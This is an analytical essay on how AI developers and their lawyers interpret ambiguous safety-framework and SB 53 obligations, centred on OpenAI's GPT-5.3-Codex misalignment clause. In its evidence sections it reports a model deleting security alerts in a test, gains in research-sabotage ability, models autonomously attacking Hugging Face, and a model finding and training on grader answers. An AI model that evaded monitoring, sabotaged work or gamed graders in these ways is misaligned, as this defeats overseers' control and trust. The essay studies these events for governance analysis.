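When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it expected its models to cross the High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future". The company's Preparedness Framework defines a High model as one that removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The model had passed the company's thresholds on three sets of hacking tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), passing all three is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be High, and OpenAI applied the label because it could not rule out that the model was High.

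A table in the framework lists the risks and safeguards for each capability threshold. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, "large-scale internal deployment" requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", which Appendix C.2 describes. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The clause is about internal deployment, meaning OpenAI's own use of the model, although most of the public argument was about its release.

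The column beside it describes two risks. The first is that attackers might use the model to automate and multiply existing kinds of cyberattack. The second is that a model that could get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring might undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. The description of the second risk begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range Autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for a serious cyberattack.

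The dispute is about whether those words in the risk column also limit the clause in the safeguards column. There are two ways to read it:

- **Cyber-alone reading:** High cyber capability AND large-scale internal deployment → misalignment safeguards.
- **Combined reading:** High cyber capability AND long-range autonomy AND large-scale internal deployment → misalignment safeguards.

The readings give different answers only about a High model that lacks long-range autonomy, or whose autonomy nobody has established.

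The framework's structure gives the combined reading some support. OpenAI calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and its staff are supposed to identify the plausible ways a risk could arise in a deployment before choosing safeguards. The cybersecurity row mentions a model escaping OpenAI's controls only together with long-range autonomy. If a model cannot act alone for long, there is arguably nothing for the misalignment safeguards to prevent.

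More of the text favours the cyber-alone reading. The safeguards column includes conditions, such as "for external deployment" in the entry on misuse, but autonomy is not among them. Appendix C.2 also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one of the claims that can satisfy the misalignment requirement, which would be odd if the requirement never applied to models lacking that capability. The combined reading also makes the cyber clause largely redundant, because the framework elsewhere proposes a misalignment report for any autonomous model that reaches High in any tracked category. The clause is not entirely redundant, because OpenAI calls that report only a "potential response".

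Zach Stein-Perlman, an outsider who follows AI companies' safety policies, noticed the problem in April 2025, ten months before it mattered. He wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, that long-range autonomy "may be the crucial capability", and that the framework was unclear. He had no release to defend or attack at the time, so his uncertainty is fairly good evidence that the wording was ambiguous.

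### How OpenAI settled the wording at release

OpenAI announced its reading in a note near the end of the system card, on the day it released the model. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that High cyber capability was enough to require the safeguards. It said its "intended meaning" was that they were needed only when that capability came with long-range autonomy. It promised to make this clearer in future versions of the framework.

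Most of the safeguards the card describes are aimed at customers who might misuse the model. They include training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations and checking the identity of some users. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also delayed full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale. These measures don't address what a misaligned model might do inside the company.

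OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, but only after the fact. It conceded that this monitoring could not prevent harm in a way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which staff show that safeguards are sufficient. On the cyber-alone reading, that comes close to admitting that OpenAI had not met the requirement. It could still have tried to rely on another claim in Appendix C.2, such as evidence that the model's values were sound, but the card contains no completed case of that kind. On the combined reading, the monitoring's weakness did not affect compliance because the requirement had not been triggered.

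OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release. Under its procedure, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews proposed changes before leadership decides on them. The public had no chance to object before the note appeared in a system card. Anthropic did amend its policy two months later, when it chose between two readings of its research threshold, though with the advantage that no release was publicly at stake.

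The critics objected to this on two grounds. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who wrote of the relevant documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Calvin thought OpenAI was calling the criteria ambiguous instead of admitting it had not followed its plan. The Midas Project also preferred the cyber-alone reading, but added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. That argument holds even if OpenAI's reading was defensible, and the November forecast strengthens it, since OpenAI knew a High model was probably coming soon.

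Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account, that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed with Calvin that the wording was unambiguous. She points out that no independent body resolves such disagreements before a model ships.

### The separate dispute about autonomy

Even on the combined reading, OpenAI needed to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model "did not demonstrate" it on proxy evaluations and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed this. A proxy evaluation tests something measurable in place of a capability that is hard to test directly. The system card gives one example, TerminalBench, a set of tasks done through a computer's command line, but OpenAI reports no autonomy score from it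 and no cut-off. The company acknowledged that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy.

OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it did not yet have evidence of it, which reversed the burden of proof. The wording dispute therefore also determined how much OpenAI had to prove, since under Appendix C.2 a company relying on lack of autonomy would have to run evaluations that "show the model cannot act autonomously".

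The system card contains evidence on both sides. In simulated network attacks, the model completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log, used the key to enter the alert system and deleted the alerts. A mistake in the test environment made this possible, and the model's attempts failed after OpenAI fixed it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis.

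By contrast, the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of its multi-stage attack scenarios. In Irregular's other challenges, the model often gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert behaviour, but the model was much better at sabotaging AI research than the previous Codex model, scoring 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66. Apollo cautioned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI made this kind of argument about autonomy, though Apollo used short tasks and told the model to commit sabotage.

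This supports a finding that nobody had demonstrated long-range autonomy, but not the stronger finding that the model lacked it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the absence of autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reasonable ground for doubt, but a model can lead those benchmarks and still be unable to carry out a cyberattack without direction.

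Outsiders cannot check how the SAG weighed any of this, because OpenAI has not published the group's reasoning. In the framework, OpenAI promises to publish capability evaluations for tracked categories, but long-range autonomy is only a research category. OpenAI also promises to publish any context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy", which arguably includes the SAG's finding.

### Which framework was binding in February

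SB 53 gives a company's framework legal force, so the allegation depended on which document was OpenAI's framework at the time. *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that large developers had to publish a framework starting 1 January 2026. OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework, which it identifies as its SB 53 framework, until 28 May.

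The Preparedness Framework was almost certainly OpenAI's binding document under SB 53 in February. This is an inference, since the system card does not mention SB 53. But OpenAI assessed GPT-5.3-Codex under the framework, and when the Midas Project alleged a breach of the law, the company defended its reading of the text and did not argue that the framework had no legal force. If the Preparedness Framework was not its SB 53 framework, OpenAI would apparently have had none for almost five months, which would be a different violation. Anthropic avoided the question by designating a separate compliance document before the law took effect.

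The change in May would also make it harder for California to punish the same omission by a newer model's developers, because the Frontier Governance Framework does not include the clause on misalignment safeguards. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, so it is not publicly known whether the state ever examined the release.

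### After the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI kept much of its approach for the next model. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes cyber safeguards that build on those for GPT-5.3-Codex. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model attacked Hugging Face. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the state's November lawsuit over the attack.

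The wording dispute hardly matters for those models. If they could attack a company for days without human direction, they had long-range autonomy, and both readings require misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, made this point in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), asking "where are the safeguards now". OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about its risk levels and said it would publish a technical report after a review. The attack does not prove that the February finding was wrong, since GPT-5.3-Codex was an earlier model.

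Johnston was more cautious about whether the models had reached Critical, the framework's highest level. He thought a plain reading put them there, but acknowledged that the threshold refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and that the flaws used in the attack might not qualify. When OpenAI later judged its Astra model to be Critical, it reported monitoring all of the model's agentic uses for misalignment, including during training and testing, with a security response that could interrupt dangerous activity. OpenAI's monitoring in February could not interrupt such activity.

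### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project alleged at least three more violations of SB 53 by OpenAI, this time under the Frontier Governance Framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not assigned risk tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards gave results under the Preparedness Framework instead. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation.

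OpenAI's framework defines three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control. It defines none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", and it does not attach particular safeguards to any tier. OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", but it also states without qualification that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. The text is looser than Fortune's description of it as a promise to give each model a tier from one to three in all four categories, with particular safeguards for each tier.

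The framework covers reporting in two sentences. The results of risk assessments "are documented in a Safety and Security Model Report", which OpenAI equates with the transparency report under SB 53. OpenAI also promises that when a model launches, it will publish "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting". Neither sentence mentions tiers, and "details" need not include them. The phrase "or in other reporting" also lets OpenAI publish the details somewhere other than a system card. Leaving a tier out of a system card is therefore not clearly a breach of the framework's wording.

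SB 53 limits that defence because it requires public summaries of catastrophic risk assessments in the transparency report. If the system card serves as the transparency report, it should contain those summaries. OpenAI told Fortune that it shares findings "through our system cards and safety frameworks" and did not point to any separate report.

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, readers probably lose little from the missing labels. The definitions of High and Critical closely match those of Tier 2 and Tier 3, so a reader can usually work out the tier from the Preparedness Framework result. Readers can't do the same for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework covers self-improvement but has no overall rating for loss of control. The Midas Project's complaint centres on this gap. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, which may excuse it from assigning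 a tier. But it also says it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. SB 53 seems to require a public summary of any such estimates for the three models, and if OpenAI made none, it departed from its own framework.

The allegation is therefore stronger if it claims that an assessment is missing than if it claims that labels are missing. To prove it, someone would have to check whether other material in the system cards, such as tests for deception or sabotage, amounts to a summary of loss-of-control risk under a different heading.

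OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. On this reading, the second document is more a guide to existing practices than a separate procedure for staff to carry out. OpenAI had described the two documents in much the same way in May, before the complaint. But in the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also describes the document as the protocols it uses to assess and manage catastrophic risks, and SB 53 requires the company to follow them.

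### Who chose each reading

OpenAI adopted the combined reading for GPT-5.3-Codex, but the system card attributes it only to "we". The spokesperson's statement connects the SAG to the finding about autonomy, which is a judgement about evidence, but does not establish that the SAG also chose how to read the clause. The framework gives the SAG the final say when it is ambiguous whether a model is covered. GPT-5.3-Codex clearly was covered, and the framework has no similar rule for ambiguous safeguards.

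The SAG may have influenced the reading earlier, through its power to approve threat models. OpenAI wrote that its cybersecurity work had focused mainly on misuse because it had identified misuse as the most immediate danger in its threat modelling. Staff who worked from that analysis would have had less reason to prepare misalignment safeguards, regardless of who later interpreted the clause.

OpenAI has not published anything from April 2025 showing that its drafters intended the combined reading. The wording of the risk column is some evidence that they did, but staff may have noticed the problem only when they compared a nearly finished model with the text. The framework requires OpenAI to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary of the SAG's recommendations, so internal records may show which happened.

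Even less is known about the tiers. OpenAI promises continuing legal and compliance reviews of whether its risk management follows the Frontier Governance Framework, and lawyers may have concluded that the system cards did not need tiers. But the staff who write the cards may have just kept their existing format, in which case nobody made a deliberate choice until the Midas Project complained and OpenAI had to defend the result. Or OpenAI may have assigned tiers and recorded them in the model reports it sends to the EU.

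## What lawyers, compliance officers and policy staff do with vague text

Nobody outside OpenAI knows if its lawyers ever considered whether its system cards needed risk tiers. Lawyers' role in such decisions is especially hard to study because the law lets companies keep legal advice secret, and AI companies publish very little about how their legal staff work. Most of the evidence comes from privacy and social media, where researchers have interviewed staff and courts have ordered companies to hand over documents.

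### How a company lawyer works through an unclear duty

Company lawyers tend to work through an unclear duty in roughly the same order. One such duty is SB 53's requirement to report on each "substantially modified version" of a frontier model.

The lawyer first asks whether the law applies at all, which depends on how the statute defines its terms and on facts such as how much computing power went into training the model. If the law doesn't apply, the legal inquiry ends there, however dangerous the conduct was. Pho reported on one example, the Hugging Face attack, which fell outside SB 53.

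If the law does apply, the lawyer lists the defensible readings. A defensible reading needs some support in the text, the law's purpose or what regulators have accepted before, but it does not have to be the best reading. For example, "substantially modified" might cover any update that raises a model's scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, or only an update that needed a large new training run. The lawyer could also argue that the definition in the company's own framework settles what the term means.

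People can also miss an ambiguity. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test of how well language models judge compliance with the EU AI Act, used six human annotators, three for each excerpt, because such judgements are subjective. The annotators could flag scores they found difficult but flagged few, possibly because they struggled to tell which cases were hard.

Lawyers next weigh the likelihood and consequences of enforcement. If a lawyer thought there was a 5 percent chance of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected fine for skipping one report would be $50,000. A company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even the full fine would be less than a day's revenue. A careful lawyer would also consider legal fees, bad publicity and the risk that legislators respond with a stricter law, which are harder to estimate.

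The lawyer then sets out the options and their risks, and an executive usually chooses. The advice can lose important detail as people pass it on. "There is a reasonable argument that we don't have to report, and the state is unlikely to pursue it" can reach a product manager as "Legal says it's fine". The manager then can't tell whether the lawyer thought the reading was correct or just unlikely to cause trouble.

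A company's lawyers decide how much of their advice to write down. A memo can help the company rely on SB 53's good-faith exception. But a memo that sets out a stricter reading and the company's reasons for rejecting it would also be useful to the state, if a court let the state see it. Lawyers may therefore prefer to give sensitive advice orally.

The closest thing to a study of this routine is *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2018), which reports interviews with 14 outside lawyers at private firms who worked on privacy, including the privacy policies that companies show their users. Most researched the statutes, the guidance and the settlements of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and then asked the client's in-house lawyers how the company used data. Few spoke to the leaders of the engineering teams. A lawyer working this way can understand the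 law but apply it to a mistaken description of the product. One lawyer said she wrote privacy policies "for the FTC" because nobody else reads them. In-house lawyers can presumably reach engineers more easily, though Waldman thought that using them as go-betweens could weaken the result.

### Legal risk is a different question from safety

A lawyer who estimates legal risk considers how likely someone is to enforce a rule against the company and what that would cost, while a safety researcher considers how likely the model is to hurt people. A company might be penalized for leaving risk tiers out of a system card even if nobody is harmed, and a model can be dangerous in a way that no statute covers. SB 53's maximum fine is also only a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage that the law treats as catastrophic. Lawsuits by victims could cost a company far more, but only after the harm had happened.

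Lawyers can also accept more doubt than safety researchers can. A lawyer can properly tell a client that a reading is defensible while expecting a court to reject it. A safety researcher who gave a model the same benefit of the doubt would be doing the job badly. OpenAI's reading of its misalignment clause was defensible in the lawyer's sense, although more of the text supported the opposite reading. Whether the reading was defensible had no bearing on whether GPT-5.3-Codex was safe to use inside the company.

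Lawyers and researchers can even disagree about whether to study a product's dangers. The research helps a company reduce them, but it also creates evidence that the company knew about them. The best-documented example comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In D.C. Superior Court's *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Yvonne Williams described four documents from 2022 and 2023 in which Meta researchers discussed what the company's lawyers had told them. In two, researchers relayed advice to remove findings that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use the findings. In another, they discussed the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth was about a presentation the researchers had planned to give to Meta's executives, so the advice may have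 affected what the executives learned.

Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports that Meta called these routine and appropriate discussions between lawyers and their client. The judge found only probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice for misconduct. She did not decide whether anyone had followed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). Lawyers can also have innocent reasons to edit research, since a careless sentence that overstates a finding can mislead a jury years later. But evaluators at AI companies write the same kind of document about their models, and their lawyers have the same reason to worry about who might read it.

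### What privilege hides, and from whom

Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer if their purpose was legal advice. At a company, the privilege belongs to the company, not to individual employees, and it can cover a lawyer's messages to junior staff. The company has to prove that the privilege applies.

Courts protect these communications so that clients will speak frankly and lawyers can talk them out of breaking the law. Williams quoted a saying attributed to the American lawyer Elihu Root, that half of a decent lawyer's practice is "telling would-be clients that they are damned fools and should stop". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, supporting Meta's position, argues that businesses rely on privilege when they seek advice in emerging areas of law. The argument has some force for AI safety,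 which is one of those areas. A lawyer afraid to write "this reading is weak and we should not rely on it" would be less useful to an AI company, and probably to the public.

Privilege depends on confidentiality, though, so lawyers have a reason to limit who sees their advice, and an engineer may receive an instruction without the reasoning behind it. When a requirement is ambiguous, the reasoning can matter more than the instruction. Suppose a lawyer accepts a narrow reading of a safeguard because the current model cannot act alone for long. That reading should lapse once a later model can act alone for longer, but an engineer who was told only that the safeguard does not apply will probably keep leaving it out.

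People outside the company see even less. If lawyers chose OpenAI's reading of its misalignment clause, legal privilege probably covers any memo they wrote. OpenAI's employees can request summaries of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, but those summaries would not necessarily include anything the lawyers had told the group.

Recent cases against Meta and OpenAI tested several limits of privilege. One limit is that it does not cover business advice from a lawyer. In August 2026 a federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, considered whether a former Meta researcher, Jason Sattizahn, could testify that in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that she regarded a lawyer's comments on ongoing research as business advice. She refused to block the testimony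 as a whole and said she would consider each communication separately. She also held that one exhibit was entirely a lawyer's legal opinion and had to stay confidential. She doubted that Sattizahn's virtual reality work was relevant to a case about social media.

Three months earlier, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang had been more protective of privilege in the same group of lawsuits. He held that it covered messages in which in-house lawyers urged an employee to alter a slide deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). But he ordered Meta to produce the original deck. Gonzalez Rogers treated underlying research similarly. In her hypothetical, a lawyer tells a researcher to change report "A" and the company publishes the result as "A1". The lawyer's message could stay secret, but the researcher could still testify about what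 was in A. A court may therefore see an early draft by an evaluator at an AI company even if it never sees the lawyer's comments on it.

Williams relied on a different limit, the crime-fraud exception, which removes protection from advice that a client uses to commit a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. Federal judges in California rejected that argument about Meta's research documents, in Kang's order and in a January ruling covered by Field (2026) in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*. Still, the District's appeals court declined to overturn Williams's order in July 2026, holding that she had made no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Meta Platforms Inc v. District of Columbia* (2026). That test is hard for Meta to meet, so the decision is a weak endorsement of her order. A company lawyer who comments on a safety study today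 can't be sure which approach a court will take.

A company can also lose privilege by talking about its reasons. Authors who sued OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted to know why it had deleted two datasets of pirated books. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), OpenAI first said it had deleted them because it no longer used them, and then said its reasons were privileged. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang held that OpenAI had waived the privilege. She ordered it to hand over its in-house lawyers' messages about the deletion, which she thought could help show that any infringement was wilful, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). But she found that the authors had failed to establish the crime-fraud exception. In *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again*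 (2025), the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World expected OpenAI to appeal.

The waiver ruling could matter for safety law too. If a company used SB 53's good-faith exception to defend its reading of a term, a court could decide that the company had put its lawyers' advice at issue. The company would then have to drop the defence or disclose the advice. No court has yet decided this under SB 53, and the ruling concerned wilful copyright infringement, which is a different legal question, so it may not carry over.

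### Whether vague law made privacy officers stronger

For decades researchers have studied the compliance officers who handle privacy, and they disagree about what vague law does to those officers' power.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, two professors at Berkeley, found that vague text helped. Their 2011 paper, *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, drew on interviews with American chief privacy officers, the executives in charge of how a company handles personal data. They chose officers whose peers had identified them as leaders. There were nine, according to *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020). The project later spread to Europe, and *Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) describes more than 60 interviews, held between 2008 and 2012, most of them face to face and lasting about two hours. The researchers also read organisation charts and process documents.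 By the time their book *Privacy on the Ground* came out in 2015, they had done more than 100 interviews in five countries.

The American officers said the law left so much open that top managers could not tell what a good privacy programme would look like, so managers deferred to their privacy officers. One officer's bosses wanted "a wonderful privacy program" and added, "you tell us what that means". The officers used this interpretive authority to write what some called "company law", internal rules that went beyond the statutes and followed what customers expected.

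The European comparison fits this account. In France, regulators had traditionally decided what privacy meant, and the privacy leads were junior staff who did little to interpret it. Bamberger and Mulligan told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, in an interview about their book, that the strongest privacy officers worked at leading firms in the United States and Germany.

But vagueness cannot be the whole explanation. In 1994 the management scholar H. Jeff Smith studied seven American companies and found that they neglected privacy, which he blamed on the ambiguity of the law. The law was still patchy and ambiguous when Bamberger and Mulligan began their interviews about 14 years later, but companies faced more pressure from outside. The FTC had begun to bring privacy cases, states had passed laws that made companies disclose data breaches, and journalists and campaigners were paying attention.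 Some of the officers owed their jobs to FTC actions against their employers. Vague law seems to strengthen the person who interprets it only when executives expect someone outside the company to punish a bad interpretation.

Waldman studied people lower down, interviewing nearly 80 engineers, programmers and designers over 16 months in 2016 and 2017. He based *Designing Without Privacy* on those who had worked at high-tech companies and on the 14 law-firm lawyers. Earlier interviewees referred about a third of his interviewees, and he found many of the rest at conferences and through a professional network. Many of them thought privacy meant encryption, or giving users notice of what happens to their data. Eleven remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, one of them in a five-minute talk. When a privacy question did come up, engineers often settled it themselves,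 and one said the team decided "according to our best intuition".

### Why the two accounts differ

Some of the difference comes from whom the researchers asked. Bamberger and Mulligan asked officers known for excellence about their own authority, and wrote that they did not intend the answers to represent companies in general. Waldman, who did not claim a representative sample either, asked the people who were supposed to carry out such officers' policies. Both accounts could be true of a single company if the officer is free to decide what privacy means and the engineers never hear about the decision. In 2018 Waldman presented his results similarly, as a sign that the officers' vision was "not yet fully realized".

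But Bamberger and Mulligan also spoke to engineers, so rank doesn't explain everything, and their sample of firms was unusual as well. Google is a useful test because its structure resembled the one they recommended, with privacy specialists meant to work alongside product teams. Former employees told Waldman that the privacy team concentrated on security and mostly cleared products at the end of the design process. One recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". These are a few people's memories of a very large company, but they suggest that a structure can look right on an organisation chart and have little effect on design.

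The years between the studies may matter too. The profession was growing fast, and its main association claimed 25,000 members by 2015. Work that once depended on a respected individual's judgement may have become routine as companies hired more people to do it. The studies can't confirm this because they don't follow the same companies over time.

Waldman's *Privacy Law's False Promise* draws on interviews with engineers, privacy staff and sellers of compliance software, as well as product demonstrations and industry literature. It argues that compliance staff recast vague duties as ways to reduce corporate risk, so that audits and paper trails replace protection. Waldman links this process to legal endogeneity. *Industry Unbound* (Waldman, 2021) goes further, using internal documents and nearly four years of interviews, surveys and field observation. It argues that management deliberately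 weakens privacy offices and promotes people whose reading of the law suits the company, and that staff who sincerely consider themselves privacy advocates end up carrying out routines that serve data collection.

If Waldman is right, a privacy officer's freedom to interpret the law is weak evidence of power, because management may allow it only while it likes the interpretations. Bamberger and Mulligan's best reply is the change in Yahoo's behaviour. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information that identified a dissident journalist, who went to prison. Some years later it fought the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court. They say the law on the books had not changed in between, but that Yahoo had given its privacy and law enforcement staff more power and resources. This is one case, and the public condemnation of Yahoo after 2004 could explain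 much of the change. Solove, who interviewed Waldman for TeachPrivacy and runs a business that sells privacy training, thinks many privacy programmes are generally good but that Waldman's criticisms need an answer.

Neither side offers a systematic count of the times a privacy officer's reading changed a product against the company's commercial interest. A similar count would be the most useful evidence about AI companies too. Like the privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan describe, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a senior person with wide discretion over open-ended text. Waldman's results are a reason to ask the engineers who build the tests, as well as the officer, what a requirement means in practice, and to expect the officer's influence to depend partly on whether California enforces SB 53.

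There is less recent research on AI governance staff, and most of it concerns ordinary software companies. In *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), software practitioners assessed requirements from the EU AI Act and ranked ways of meeting them. They favoured requirements that helped users or their own work, and regarded those about verification as box-ticking. That is awkward for frontier safety law, since much of SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice consists of duties to test, document and report. Samarin, Narla and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 American privacy engineers, whose job is to build privacy into products, and found that companies still define the role loosely and put it in different parts of the organisation. Specialised legal work on AI also seems to be a small field. In *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026), an analysis of American privacy job postings, legal oversight of AI made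 up only 1.7 percent of the material, compared with 3.8 percent for general legal compliance. AI companies may advertise such jobs under other headings.

### Public policy staff as rule-makers

Public policy staff often know what the drafters of a vague phrase wanted to achieve, but whether that knowledge affects products depends on their position in the company. The American privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan studied spent about half their time with government, campaigners and other outsiders, and used what they learned to write internal rules. Privacy officers in Spain also worked on government relations, along with compliance, but had much less contact with the business units.

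The clearest evidence of policy staff approving rules for AI comes from Meta. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" (carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, 2025). The standards defined what behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards.

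The standards allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of protected characteristics such as race. They also let a chatbot write false stories about real people if it added a disclaimer. In each case, a specific permission narrowed a principle that most readers would have read more broadly. A contractor labeling a chatbot's answer would probably follow the permission, because that is the part that resembles the case at hand.

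Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited sexualised content about children. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters questioned, and it declined to share the updated document.

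Stone treated the general policy as Meta's real rule and the examples as mistakes. The people who trained the chatbots had been told the opposite in a document that three departments had approved. Perhaps the reviewers thought the policy permitted the examples, or perhaps none of them read all 200 pages closely. When several departments sign the same document, each can assume that another has checked the difficult part. Senator Ed Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* called it "inexplicable" that the passage had ever been included. Reuters did not report which department wrote the passage or whether the policy staff objected to anything.

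The standards may also reflect Meta's habits as a social media company. Its staff had years of practice in deciding which posts to leave up, and a platform can allow an offensive post without saying the same thing itself. Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' speech rules at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that a company that generates such material itself is in a different position from one that lets a user post it. A reviewer who read the standards as another set of moderation rules could have approved many of the permissions because they seemed familiar.

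## How a reading becomes a test, a threshold or a control

After a company settles what a requirement means, staff still have to apply it to a model. They choose something measurable to represent the danger, set a cut-off, decide how hard to test and how to treat an unclear result, and then build a safeguard. Each of these choices can change which models count as dangerous, so each is a further interpretation of the requirement. Companies rarely say who makes these choices. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the risk reports, so researchers with no legal role probably make most of the choices there.

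### From "significantly help" to a score of 0.80

One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Testing that directly would mean helping someone make a weapon, so for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from the second half of 2026, Anthropic used three kinds of automated test as proxies. The model had to plan how to acquire a virus, answer virology questions that included images, and design DNA fragments that could get past screening at companies that make DNA to order. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped develop all three, so people outside Anthropic had a part in deciding what "help" means in practice.

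Each test needs a cut-off. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on the planning tasks as notable, and the model scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other. With a cut-off of 0.85, only the second score would have been notable. On the image questions, the cut-off is the average score of human experts, 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. That cut-off is easier to defend because it is based on real people's scores, although outscoring experts on a quiz is different from helping a student in a laboratory. On the DNA test, the model met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, and even the "low concern" level requires all ten. Anthropic doubts that this test means much because the grader can pass designs that would not work and reject some that might. It plans to drop the test. Researchers therefore had to decide how much weight to give each proxy.

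Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a test in which models speed up a piece of code. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up with forty, so the same model fell just short of the eight-hour mark with the standard scaffold and passed the forty-hour mark with the experimental one.

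Anthropic's policy used to specify some of this effort, for instance by setting aside 1 percent of computing power to draw out a model's best performance. In October 2024, the company replaced such figures with a general requirement to match the effort it would expect from potential adversaries, because specific methods go out of date. Testers now have to estimate how much effort that is.

They also have to decide which results count. In one forecasting test, Mythos Preview found the answers the grader was using and trained on them. Anthropic excluded runs like this, which makes sense when measuring how well the model forecasts. But the same run might be the most informative one in a test of whether a model could defeat its developer's controls.

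Anthropic handles unclear evidence differently for different thresholds. It finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 can significantly help novices make weapons, and treats the model as if it can. For automated AI research, it judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though it held that view "with less confidence than for any prior model". The additional work each finding would require may explain the difference. The safeguards against novices were already in place, and Anthropic acknowledges that in such cases it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed the threshold, whereas crossing the research threshold would bring new obligations.

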